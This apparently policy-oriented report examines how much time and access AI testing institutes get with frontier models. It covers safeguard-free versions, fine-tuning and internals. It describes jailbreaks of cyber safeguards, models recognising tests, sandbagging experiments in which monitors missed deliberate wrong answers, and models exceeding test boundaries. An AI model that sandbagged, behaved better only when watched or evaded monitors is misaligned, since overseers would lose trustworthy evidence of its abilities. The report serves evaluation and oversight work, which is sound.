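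On AISI's short cyber tasks, success rose steadily with the token budget. Models needed at least 10 million tokens to solve about 8% of the tasks, and up to 50 million for some. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. One of AISI's simulated attacks on a computer network would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

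AISI also estimated the length of task that each model has an 80% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need. This is the model's time horizon. For the most capable models, the estimated horizon on cyber tasks was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. A government that saw only the 2-hour estimate would badly underestimate the risk. Progress over the past year also looked faster with the larger budget, with a trend about 60% steeper.

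Extra computing did not help on HealthBench, a set of healthcare tasks, where every model stopped improving within its usual budget. UK AI Security Institute researchers think extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an attack. The evidence that it helps is therefore strong for cyber tests and much weaker for areas such as advice on biological weapons.

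A daily token cap can make testing use up an entire access window. Suppose an institute wants to make 10 attempts at each of 10 tasks, and the developer allows it 200 million tokens a day. If each attempt can use up to 2.5 million tokens, the institute needs at most 250 million and finishes by early on the second day. If each attempt can use up to 50 million, it could need 5 billion, which would take 25 days. The developer could shorten this by raising the cap, since separate attempts can run at the same time. But extra capacity does less to speed up an agent's work on a single long task, because each step depends on the last.

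The expert work needed also varies between models. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to break two models' safeguards. If the weaker model took an expert one hour, the stronger one would take a 40-hour working week, and a five-day testing window could be barely enough.

A simple formula shows what this does to the chance of finding a flaw. If a flaw takes *m* hours to find on average, the chance that testers find it within *h* hours is

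*chance = 1 − e^(−h/m)*

where *e* is about 2.718. Two testers working eight-hour days have 80 hours in five days and 320 hours in twenty.

| Average time needed to find the flaw | Chance after 5 days (80 hours) | Chance after 20 days (320 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 86% | Over 99% |
| 400 hours | 18% | 55% |

The extra 15 days triple the chance of finding the hard flaw but do little for the easy one, which the testers would probably have found in the first week. If the testers find nothing in five days, that is fairly good evidence that there is no easy flaw, but they would miss a hard one 82% of the time. In the formula, the chance of finding a flaw depends on the testers' combined hours, so eight testers with five days do as well as two with twenty.

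The formula assumes that testers who haven't found the flaw yet are as likely to find it in the next hour as they were in the first. In real testing, the rate varies. Testers may spend the first two days getting their software to work with the model, which would cut their chance of finding the hard flaw from 18% to 11% in a five-day window, but only from 55% to 51% in a twenty-day one. In a longer test, they may also run out of ideas after two weeks, and then the last week would add less than the formula predicts.

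### Whether the findings arrive in time

Testers can have a long access window but a short lead time between sharing their results and the model's release. METR received GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August. OpenAI released the model on 7 August, so the access window was 28 days but the lead time was six days, including a weekend.

AISI's test of Claude Opus 4.5 left even less time. It began on Thursday 13 November and lasted eight days, so it ended on Thursday 20 November if weekends are counted. Anthropic released the model the following Monday. If AISI delivered its conclusions as soon as it finished, Anthropic had one working day and a weekend to respond.

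In a seven-day window, each extra day of testing leaves one less day to fix problems. In 2024, even AISI's light tier of testing took one to two weeks, including checks and write-up, so a window that short would have left no time for fixes.

Testers can reduce the problem by reporting findings to the developer as they go. According to the Future of Life Institute, outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 sent Anthropic summaries of their initial findings, and Anthropic tried to reproduce them. Early reporting works well for a single clear flaw, but less well for conclusions that depend on the complete set of results.

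A test report can arrive before a model's launch but too late to inform the decision to launch it. Suppose a company decides on Tuesday to launch a model on Friday, and the report arrives on Wednesday. The company could still change its mind, but by then it may have briefed customers and journalists. Developers publish their release dates but rarely the dates of their decisions, so outsiders can calculate how long before the launch a report arrived, but not whether it arrived before the decision.

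### When the released model is different

Developers can give testers more time by supplying an early checkpoint, but they may keep training the model afterwards. Claude Opus 4.5 changed so that one of AISI's findings no longer held.

AISI compared how often Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned, without prompting, that they might be in a test. This matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. When the models wrote out their reasoning, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned testing in 36.3% of cases and the early Opus 4.5 in 17.1%. Without reasoning, the rates were 26.5% and 12.7%. The rate seemed to have roughly halved in the new model, but Anthropic reported that it rose during the rest of training and ended up close to Sonnet 4.5's.

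AISI's main conclusion seems to have held up better. Anthropic ran its own tests on both versions, saw no significant change in sabotage-related behaviour, and expected that AISI's tests would not have found sabotage in the released model either. That is plausible, but it is the developer's own judgment. Briefly repeating AISI's tests on the final version would have given stronger evidence.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes a similar change in the previous model. When Anthropic's researchers repeated one of their experiments on an earlier version, that version mentioned testing less often than the released model and misbehaved slightly more. They attributed the later improvement partly to the model's growing awareness of tests and partly to genuinely better behaviour. An institute that tested only the early version would have somewhat overestimated how much the released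 model misbehaves in tests, and might have missed why its behaviour was improving.

In 2024, the AI Security Institute was considering doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which are available earlier and resemble the one the developer will release. It had not decided how similar the proxies needed to be, or how to check that results carried over to the released model. A developer can also supply both versions. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside testers early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. An institute with both can run its slower tests on the early version and use the last few days before launch to check whether the main results still hold.

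Results can also go out of date after release. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that changes to a model, its surrounding software or its users' behaviour can make an accurate finding misleading "within days or weeks". They propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds and withdraw it automatically when those conditions change.

### Use inside the company before outside testing

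A developer's staff may start using a model before its public release. According to the Future of Life Institute, outside testers finished their safety tests of GPT-5 after OpenAI had deployed it broadly inside the company. xAI and Z.ai told the institute that their outside tests were complete before broad internal use.

Some risks begin at public release. A stranger can't ask a model for help with a biological weapon while only the developer's employees can use it. Other risks begin as soon as staff give the model real work. It might write insecure code, sabotage research, take unauthorised actions on company systems or be stolen. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can cause harm even if its developer never releases it, and they want audits to cover internal use.

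AISI tested whether Claude Opus 4.5 would sabotage safety research inside an AI company. This test is most useful before employees rely on the model for such research. AISI began it 11 days before the public release. An institute could test every model before release and still be too late each time, because employees could already be relying on the model.

### Why developers keep windows short

The most obvious reason testers get so little time is the launch schedule. Developers compete to release better models, and a test of 20 business days may delay a release. In early 2026, *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, a review on the forum LessWrong, put the time between even Anthropic's releases at a month or two, so a test of that length can take up most of the gap between models. The reviewer still complained that outside testers get only days, writing, "This is not enough time." The reviewer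 objected more to the testing than to the model, and expected that they would have been comfortable releasing it after proper tests.

Testers can reduce the delay by preparing in advance, as AISI does, and by starting on an early checkpoint while the developer is still training the model. However, results from an early checkpoint may not apply to the final version. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a model may change significantly over 20 business days. That is a good reason for saving some testing time for the final version, but not for giving testers less time overall.

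Longer tests also take up more of the developer's staff time, because staff have to set up access, answer questions and oversee the work. To reduce this burden, Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each test and using standard terms, so that the two sides don't negotiate from scratch every time. They also suggest that a developer with little time to offer could partly make up for it by providing more information about the model or deeper access to it. For example, testers who can see the probabilities behind a model's answers need fewer repeated runs. This can't fully replace time, because testers need time to use the extra access.

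A small update arguably doesn't need four weeks of testing, since most of the easy flaws should turn up in the first week, and AEF-1 reserves its 20 days for substantially new systems. The case for four weeks is stronger for a major release, where the institute is looking for abilities that earlier models lacked and may have to build new tests to find them. OpenAI managed to give METR a first checkpoint of GPT-5, a major release, four weeks before launch.

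## Do testers see the model without its safeguards?

Testers sometimes get models without safeguards. In 2025, Anthropic gave both institutes versions of its models with no safeguards, and OpenAI gave AISI versions that would not refuse requests. NIST wrote in 2026 that CAISI often receives such versions, but neither institute has published a list of which models it received this way. The version matters as much as the length of access, because testers may learn less about a model's abilities in a month with a version that refuses dangerous requests than in a week with one that answers them.

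### Ability and safeguards are separate questions

A test can measure what a model is able to do, or check whether its safeguards stop people from getting it to do those things. The working paper *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the difference between how a model could behave and how it would behave. Testers need a version that attempts every task when they measure ability, and the final safeguards that customers will face when they check whether those safeguards hold.

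SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested both the abilities and the safeguards of GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the results. In one test of ability, a version that would not refuse requests had to rebuild biological AI models from published papers, and it reached 83% of the published performance. A version with safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of harmless ones. The ability test doesn't show how often the public model would refuse a customer's request, and the refusal rate doesn't show how much a criminal would be helped by the answers the model should have refused to give.

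Confusing the two questions can make a model look safer than it is. Meta tested Llama 3 by checking whether it complied with harmful requests. Paskov and colleagues objected that Meta had not accounted for people removing the safeguards, which they can do cheaply by retraining the model. This gap was serious because anyone could download Llama 3. A company that keeps its model on its own servers faces less risk from retraining, but a jailbreak or theft could still give people access to capabilities that the safeguards had blocked.

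### How a refusal can look like inability

Suppose a test has 100 tasks and a model can solve 60 of them. If it refuses half of the tasks at random, it attempts 50, solves about 30 and scores 30%. Anyone who sees only the score will think the model can solve half as many tasks as it actually can.

Testers who have only the safeguarded version can try to correct for this. They can leave out the tasks the model refused, as SecureBio did for some of its Astra scores, or count every refusal as a success, as OpenAI did to get an upper limit. How well either correction works depends on which tasks the model refuses. In this table, the model can always solve 60 of the 100 tasks and always refuses 50.

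| Tasks the model refuses | Raw score | Refusals left out | Refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 at random | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| 50 that it could solve | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| 40 that it couldn't solve and 10 that it could | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Leaving out refusals gives the right answer only in the first row, and real refusals are unlikely to be random because developers train models to refuse the most dangerous requests. Counting refusals as successes never understates the model's ability but can overstate it, by 40 percentage points in the last row. An otherwise identical version that never refused would score 60% in every row without any correction.

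Refusals can determine whether a model appears to cross a danger threshold. On a 60-question OpenAI test of the practical know-how behind biological weapons, Astra scored 63.33%, below the 80% expert score that OpenAI uses as a threshold. When OpenAI counted refusals and incomplete answers as successes, the score was 90%. On three other biology tests, the same adjustment added 4 to 15 percentage points but did not take Astra across a threshold.

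Refusals also make models harder to compare. Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributed the large changes in its reported scores mostly to safety training. An institute that tracked only raw scores could mistake a new model's higher refusal rate for lower capability.

### What "without safeguards" can mean

Developers can remove several safeguards separately. The most thorough option for measuring ability is a helpful-only model, one never trained to refuse. Testers can give it the full set of dangerous tasks and grade what it produces. But these tests don't measure the refusals customers will encounter, and the model may be helpful-only in just one subject. OpenAI called the version it gave SecureBio "bio-railfree", which suggests the model might still have refused requests about cyberattacks.

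Another option is to switch off the filters on prompts and answers. The model can still refuse requests, so testers can see how well its training works without the filters. If they switch off one protection at a time, they can also find out which one stops an attack. In a test that began in July 2026, AISI switched off the cyber filters on GPT-5.6 Sol to measure its underlying ability, according to OpenAI. Any task the model refused would still have lowered its score.

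Developers can suspend account bans too. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company did this for AISI, so that testers could keep attacking after setting off alarms that would get a customer banned. This speeds up the search for flaws, but a successful attack is then weaker evidence that a real attacker would succeed. Late in that work, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to get past the whole system, and it set off many alarms while developing them. A real attacker would probably have lost their account first. If AISI had reported only that it broke the safeguards, it would have exaggerated the danger from ordinary users.

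Testers may also get to read the model's raw reasoning, while customers may see only a summary. This access does not remove any safeguard, but Charnock and colleagues note that it can help testers distinguish a refusal or a suspiciously weak performance from a real limit on ability. For example, a model might work out the correct answer in its reasoning and then give the user a vague one.

AISI's work on Astra shows why testers want the raw reasoning. When AISI used the customer version of the service, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing in long simulated cyberattacks. The raw reasoning was mostly understandable, though more compressed than in earlier models.

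But testers now learn less from raw reasoning than they used to. AISI estimated that, without writing out any reasoning, Astra had an even chance of solving maths problems with a time horizon of about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. It warned that the estimate might be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training. Astra also followed instructions about what its reasoning should look like in 93% of cases, up from 48%.

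OpenAI found a related problem with sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose. Its researchers told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of Astra's deliberate wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Because Astra was following instructions, this isn't evidence that it sandbags without being told to. But if a model did, testers could underestimate it even if they had a helpful-only version and could read all of its reasoning.

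### Which versions the institutes received

NIST made the broadest statement in May 2026, when it wrote that developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. "Frequently" could mean nine tests in ten or one in three, and "reduced" could mean anything from one disabled filter to almost no protection. NIST did not say which developers or models this applied to.

The developers have given more detail. On 12 September 2025, OpenAI published an account of its work with the two institutes, and Anthropic published its own, *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The table combines these accounts with OpenAI's 2026 disclosures and includes SecureBio for comparison.

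| System | Tester | What the developer supplied or allowed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, 2024–25 | AISI and CAISI | Versions ranging from unprotected to fully safeguarded, including helpful-only ones; early filters and their scores | Anthropic |
| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, from May 2025 | AISI | Helpful-only versions; prototype safeguards; some protections switched off; the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitors | OpenAI |
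| ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | CAISI | Early access, then the released product | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | AISI | Cyber filters switched off | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | AISI | Raw reasoning | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | SecureBio | A helpful-only version, an ordinary pre-release version and two safeguarded ones | OpenAI |

Anthropic's 2025 arrangement is the most complete in the table, because both institutes could study the model's abilities and its safeguards side by side. Testers first developed an attack against an unprotected model, then refined it to get past increasingly strong defences. If an attack failed, they could tell which layer had stopped it. Anthropic also gave them its lists of prohibited requests and the scores its filters assigned, so they could see how close an attack had come to succeeding.

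AISI confirmed in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that both companies had provided "in-depth model access", including non-public tools and details of their safeguards. It did not list the versions, so those details come only from the two companies, which had an interest in appearing cooperative. Still, the institutes could have objected to a false account, and AISI instead directed its readers to both posts.

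OpenAI described much deeper access for AISI than for CAISI, but the two were doing different jobs. AISI was attacking the safeguards against biological misuse and needed to examine their components. CAISI was looking for ways to hijack an AI agent that uses a computer on a customer's behalf, so the real product was the right thing to test. OpenAI also said that CAISI had tested cyber, chemical and biological abilities for more than a year, but didn't specify which versions of the models it tested. CAISI may well have had helpful-only models for those tests.

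Less is documented for 2026. OpenAI's account of outside tests of Astra covers AISI's work on how the model behaves and how easily people can monitor it, but SecureBio is the only tester for which it mentions a helpful-only version. The account does not mention CAISI, which may have tested Astra confidentially.

Some versions with reduced safeguards are now products, such as Mythos 5, which Anthropic released to a small number of trusted partners alongside the more heavily protected Fable 5. An institute that tests Mythos 5 should be able to measure the underlying model's abilities well in the areas where Anthropic lifted the safeguards, but would learn little about whether Fable 5's extra safeguards work.

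The 2024 joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 are too old to be a good guide to current practice. They followed the first American agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, when NIST was still describing plans to give the two companies feedback. Anthropic says its work with the institutes began with consultations and only later grew to include access at several stages of a model's development.

### Hard cases for the indicator

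A government could count only the models that its institute accessed without safeguards, instead of every model it accessed. This would better measure how well the institute can judge models' abilities, but it would still be misleading in some cases.

**AISI could not verify the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5.** In six hours, AISI developed a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request in its test, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. A configuration issue prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* also reported. Access to the model without safeguards, however long, could not have shown whether the final ones worked.

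**The unprotected version is weaker than the released one.** A helpful-only model is a separate version with its own training, so it may differ from the main model in more than its willingness to answer. OpenAI gave both versions of Astra three new biology tests built on unpublished laboratory data:

| Test | Main model | Helpful-only model | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of changes to a human protein (higher is better) | 0.40 | 0.35 | Main |
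| Which animal cells bat coronaviruses can enter (higher is better) | 0.42 | 0.45 | Helpful-only |
| Future mutations in viruses that infect bacteria (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | Helpful-only |

The differences are small and may be partly due to chance. Neither version reached OpenAI's threshold on any of the three tests, so the choice of version did not affect its conclusion. But if the threshold on the protein test had been 0.38 instead of 0.60, an institute with access only to the helpful-only model would have missed that the main model had crossed it. OpenAI reported the higher score for the protein test. An institute could sensibly do the same, but it would need access to both versions.

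Suppose one institute gets the helpful-only model and another gets only the safeguarded one. In the example with 100 tasks, the first would measure an ability of 60%, while the second would record a raw score of 30%. Each could truthfully add one model to its total. Unless the institutes told each other which versions they had used, their governments might disagree about how dangerous the model was only because the versions differed.

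An institute can also get no pre-release access, as happened to AISI when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* contrasted this with the early safeguards and filter data that AISI had received a year before. A later review can still find problems, but AISI had lost its chance to examine the safeguards while Anthropic could still change them before launch. If CAISI did receive an unprotected version, an indicator of whether any government had tested one would be positive, even though Britain would have no first-hand results.

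### The security objection

A model without safeguards is dangerous if misused, which is why it needs testing. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious tester who uses a helpful-only model to help carry out a cyberattack. An honest tester could also leak a working jailbreak or details of a filter's weaknesses. A tester who works with several companies might unintentionally reveal one company's secrets to another.

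Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) listed such risks in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for the British think tank RUSI with support from Google. They consulted 39 experts, some from AI companies. Their seven categories include theft of the model, stolen login details, accidental exposure and access that continues after it should have ended. They studied private and independent testers, not government regulators, so their ratings don't transfer directly to AISI or CAISI. But a thief who stole a government tester's login to a helpful-only model could do as much harm as one who stole a private tester's.

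The usual reply is that the developer can keep the model on its own servers while testers send it prompts over a controlled connection, so they never hold a copy that someone could steal. Charnock and colleagues add precautions from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, logs of all tester activity, and testing on the developer's premises. These measures greatly reduce the risk of theft but do less to prevent misuse, because a dishonest tester can still write down a dangerous answer. The logs would make that tester easier to catch.

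Developers seem to accept this reply, at least for testers they trust. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, its top risk level. The company encrypted saved versions of the model and tightened control over who could use them, but it still gave SecureBio a helpful-only version. Since SecureBio is a small non-profit, security alone is a weak reason to refuse the same access to a government institute with vetted staff, although a developer might reasonably want to limit it to a few people and a few weeks.

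Testing on the developer's servers can also expose government secrets. A realistic test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon may draw on secret knowledge about building one, which a developer that logs every prompt would see. Testing in classified settings, which CAISI's 2026 agreements support, could protect that knowledge. But if that means running the model on government computers, the developer has to let a copy of the model leave its servers. Secure enclaves, which are sealed computing environments, might eventually let each side keep its secrets from the other. Charnock and colleagues judge that these tools still need to become more efficient at large computations and easier to operate.

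A model without safeguards can also cause trouble even if nobody steals it and the testers are honest. In AISI's July 2026 test, the models acted as hackers inside simulated networks, with live internet access and, in GPT-5.6 Sol's case, no cyber filters. AISI later told OpenAI that models had gone beyond the limits of the test in 19 cases, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another company's models. The missing filters may not have been the cause. Moving the model to a more secure server would not remove this risk, because it depends on what an AI agent can reach from inside the test.

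## Can testers fine-tune the model or look inside it?

As far as the public record shows, neither AISI nor CAISI has fine-tuned an unreleased closed model or examined its internals. Both can do so with published open-weight models. Developers of closed models have offered the institutes helpful-only versions, raw reasoning and details of the safety filters. Experiments from 2025 suggest that fine-tuning reveals hidden abilities much more reliably than prompting. The case for examining a model's internals is weaker, because testers can get useful evidence without knowing whether to trust it.

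### What fine-tuning adds to prompting

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input, whereas prompting leaves them unchanged. The tester provides examples of the behaviour they want or rewards the model for producing it, and a training program adjusts the weights to make that behaviour more likely.

One reason to fine-tune a model or look inside it is that it may have abilities that prompts fail to bring out. Safety training often suppresses knowledge without deleting it, and testers can't try every prompt that might bring it back. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, point out that there are more possible strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. The worst behaviour that prompting finds is therefore only a lower bound on the worst the model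 could do.

Testers also fine-tune a model to imitate what other people could do to it. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model or steals a closed one can retrain it. Some developers also sell fine-tuning as a service. Charnock and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

Fine-tuning can teach a model new things as well as reveal what it already knew. If a tester trains a model on thousands of chemistry problems and its score rises, either could be the cause. Testers looking for hidden abilities therefore use as few examples as possible. The distinction matters less when testers are imitating an attacker, who benefits from the improvement whatever its cause.

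### What testers can learn from a model's internals

Output probabilities are the easiest kind of internal information to use, and they help most with rare behaviour. To have a 95% chance of seeing an answer that a model gives once in 10,000 tries, a tester would need about 30,000 samples. If the answer is short, such as one letter in a multiple-choice test, the tester can read its probability from a single run. Long answers are harder because the model could phrase the same content in many ways, each with its own tiny probability.

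Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a text. Testers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to distinguish a model's activations when it is being honest from its activations when it is pretending. They then check whether the "pretending" pattern appears during a test of dangerous abilities. Testers can also change the activations while the model runs, a technique called steering. For example, they might try to weaken the model's recognition that it is being tested and see whether it behaves worse.

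Gradients show how a small change in a model's weights or input would affect a chosen result. Developers use them to adjust the weights during training. Testers can use them to search for jailbreaks, because they indicate which changes to a prompt would bring the model closer to complying.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and colleagues, makes the standard argument for this kind of access. Hurel and colleagues summarise it as saying that black-box testers can try only a limited number of inputs, that their choice of inputs biases the results, and that they may misjudge why a model gave an answer because they don't know how it was designed. Charnock and colleagues cite the paper as showing that black-box methods are unreliable for finding jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour). Later experiments measured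 how much deeper access helps.

### Recovering suppressed knowledge

Che and colleagues, including two AISI researchers, compared prompting with attacks on a model's internals. They started with a small open-weight model from Meta, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and used eight methods to make it forget hazardous biology. They saved eight versions from each method and added one that other researchers had published, for a total of 65 models. They then tried 11 attacks on each model, five that searched for effective prompts and six that altered the model's weights or activations.

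They measured success with a multiple-choice biology test on which guessing scores about 25%. The original model scored 70%. The table gives the results for four of the eight methods, using the best version from each.

| Method of suppressing the knowledge | Score after suppression | After the best prompt attack | After the best attack on internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
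| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

A tester who could only prompt the first of these models would probably conclude that the knowledge was gone, yet altering the model's internals restored nearly all of it. The method in the last row was the most resistant to this kind of recovery, but it damaged the model so badly that the model often had trouble writing fluently.

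Fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. It took no more than 16 training steps, and for six of the eight methods a single step raised the score by over 25 percentage points. Most of the knowledge was probably still in the models, because so little training could hardly have taught them the biology from scratch.

AISI's researchers then tried prompt attacks that the rest of the team could not see. Fine-tuning matched or beat these on 60 of the 65 models. Fine-tuning is therefore a cautious way to estimate what an unknown jailbreak might achieve, but not a guaranteed upper limit, since AISI's prompts got more out of the other five models.

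The experiment probably understates the advantage over ordinary black-box access. Two of the five prompt attacks used gradients to choose their wording, and a third used the model's output probabilities, so a tester who could see only the model's answers could have used only the other two. However, every model in the experiment came from one small Llama model, and the knowledge in it had been deliberately suppressed. Frontier models may behave differently, and a multiple-choice test is weak evidence of whether a model can help with practical work.

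### Catching a model that underperforms on purpose

Fine-tuning is also the best tool so far against sandbagging, though an AISI experiment shows how hard sandbagging is to detect. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), one team of researchers prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform unless the prompt contained a secret password. It also gave some of the models odd but harmless habits to mislead a second team, which had to work out which models were underperforming, and on which tests.

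In the first round, the testers could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations. In the second, they could also fine-tune each model on up to 16 worked examples per test. They counted as right about a sandbagging model if they were at least 90% confident that it was sandbagging, and about an honest model if they were at most 50% confident that it was.

| Model | What it really did | Testers' confidence that it was sandbagging, round 1 | Round 2, with fine-tuning |
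|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed on a hacking test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The testers got one model right in the first round and two in the second. After the first round they wrote that only Cedar should be deployed, but Cedar was one of the two sandbaggers. They were also almost certain about Yew, which was a copy of the small model they were using as a trusted reference, with extra layers that did nothing. The rules rewarded extreme answers, so the testers may have exaggerated their confidence.

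Prompting misled the testers most. They expected a sandbagging model to improve unusually when they changed the prompt, but honest models often improved more than Cedar did. Probes did better and correctly pointed to Cedar across many tests, but the testers didn't trust them enough to rely on them. Their caution was reasonable, because the first team had trained Baobab and Oak to overuse double negatives, and this caused false alarms.

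Fine-tuning on a single worked example restored Cedar's hidden abilities. The testers didn't have time to try this on the hacking test, so they lost confidence in their correct verdict on Oak. When the researchers tried it after the game, fine-tuning on one example raised Oak's score on that test by about 35 percentage points. The password raised it by only 13, so fine-tuning had apparently improved the model as well as undoing the sandbagging. Fine-tuning also raised the science test score of Baobab, which wasn't sandbagging, by 10 points.

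Fine-tuning is therefore better at restoring an ability than at proving that the model was hiding it. That is good enough for an institute that only wants to know how dangerous a model could be, but the limitation is a bigger problem for one that wants to accuse a model or its developer of hiding something.

Training the models only to stop refusing had no effect on sandbagging. This suggests that a helpful-only model could attempt every task and still sandbag, so access to one doesn't fully replace the ability to fine-tune.

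The experiment also shows that fine-tuning access does little good without enough time to use it. The testers had 240 person-hours over the two rounds, enough for three people to work full-time for two weeks, and they still ran out. AISI and CAISI have typically had about a week with each model.

The final game had only two sandbagging models and one team of testers, so the experiment can't show how often these methods would work in general. Taylor and colleagues also warn that models trained to respond to a password may be easier to unlock than models that decide for themselves to underperform. A model that decides for itself might resist fine-tuning, or its written reasoning might reveal the sandbagging.

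### When the developer does the fine-tuning

A developer can also fine-tune its own model and let outsiders check the work. OpenAI did this in 2025 before releasing gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), rigorous testing of an open-weight release should cover a reasonable range of the ways an attacker could modify the model.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned gpt-oss as an attacker might. They assumed the attacker was a skilled group with at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but not enough to build a comparable model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing, then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in hacking.

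On one biology test, the ordinary version of the model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the training, it beat the human expert baseline. Part of the gain came from removing refusals and part from greater ability. On a separate test of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, it still fell short of the experts, even though the researchers had trained it for that task.

The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one of the four main biology tests and lower on the other three. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" risk level, and its safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss was below that level too. The researchers didn't fine-tune the other open-weight models in the comparison, so they probably underestimated what those models could do and overestimated how much gpt-oss would add to the risk.

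METR (2025) reviewed the method. OpenAI gave its reviewers a draft paper, a description of the training data and transcripts from an earlier trial on another model. METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI said it had adopted nine, but METR counted eight, including five of the six it considered most urgent. METR also asked for clear criteria for a "High" rating. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance, but wouldn't tell METR what they were.

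This kind of review places little burden on the developer and exposes no weights. It also uses the developer's own training tools, which are probably better than most outsiders'. But METR couldn't try its own attack, and OpenAI would consider only suggestions that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. It made one material edit at OpenAI's request, but said its conclusions did not change.

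### What the institutes have been allowed to do

The public record does not reliably show what testers have been allowed to do. Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026 that most outside assessments relied on public information and publicly available products. When developers offered more access, they usually did so through individual contracts whose terms were rarely public. An institute could have fine-tuned a closed model under such a contract without the public knowing.

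The fullest accounts, which OpenAI and Anthropic published in September 2025, don't mention fine-tuning or activations. Anthropic shared filter scores, which Charnock and colleagues would class as grey-box access, but the scores showed how the filters worked, not what was happening inside the model.

Even access to written reasoning has varied. When AISI tested whether four models would sabotage safety research, it could read the full reasoning of the three Anthropic models, including the pre-release Claude Opus 4.5, but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5 (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI later gave AISI raw reasoning from GPT-6 Astra, in 2026.

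Once an open-weight model is public, the institutes can freely fine-tune it and look inside it. In October 2026, AISI reported on open-weight protein models whose developers had tried to make them safer by removing dangerous material from the training data. The filtering worked, but its effects didn't necessarily last after fine-tuning. A tester limited to prompts could miss this kind of weakness. Finding it before release would be more useful, because a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

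Some testers outside government gained closer access in late 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that specialises in studying models' internals. Each works within an agreed scope, so some of the four may not be able to see inside the models.

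Apollo Research (2026) argued in May that governments and other outside testers need white-box access because models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Signs of this may appear in a model's written reasoning, which a black-box tester can sometimes read, but a model may also detect a test without writing anything about it. Apollo argued that testers need to see and steer the model's internals to deal with both cases. Apollo's business is testing models, so it would benefit from deeper access, but AISI found the same problem when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI's sandbagging experiment is a reason for caution about relying on white-box access, since its testers could see the activations and were still unsure how to interpret them.

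### Theft, cost and staff

Developers' main objection is security. Hurel and colleagues rated how much each kind of access adds to eight security risks. Prompting was rated high for one risk (jailbreaks), reading the model's internals for two (theft and accidental exposure), and altering them for four, including tampering with the model and using it to cause harm. They call the ratings indicative and based them partly on expert opinion because few incidents are public.

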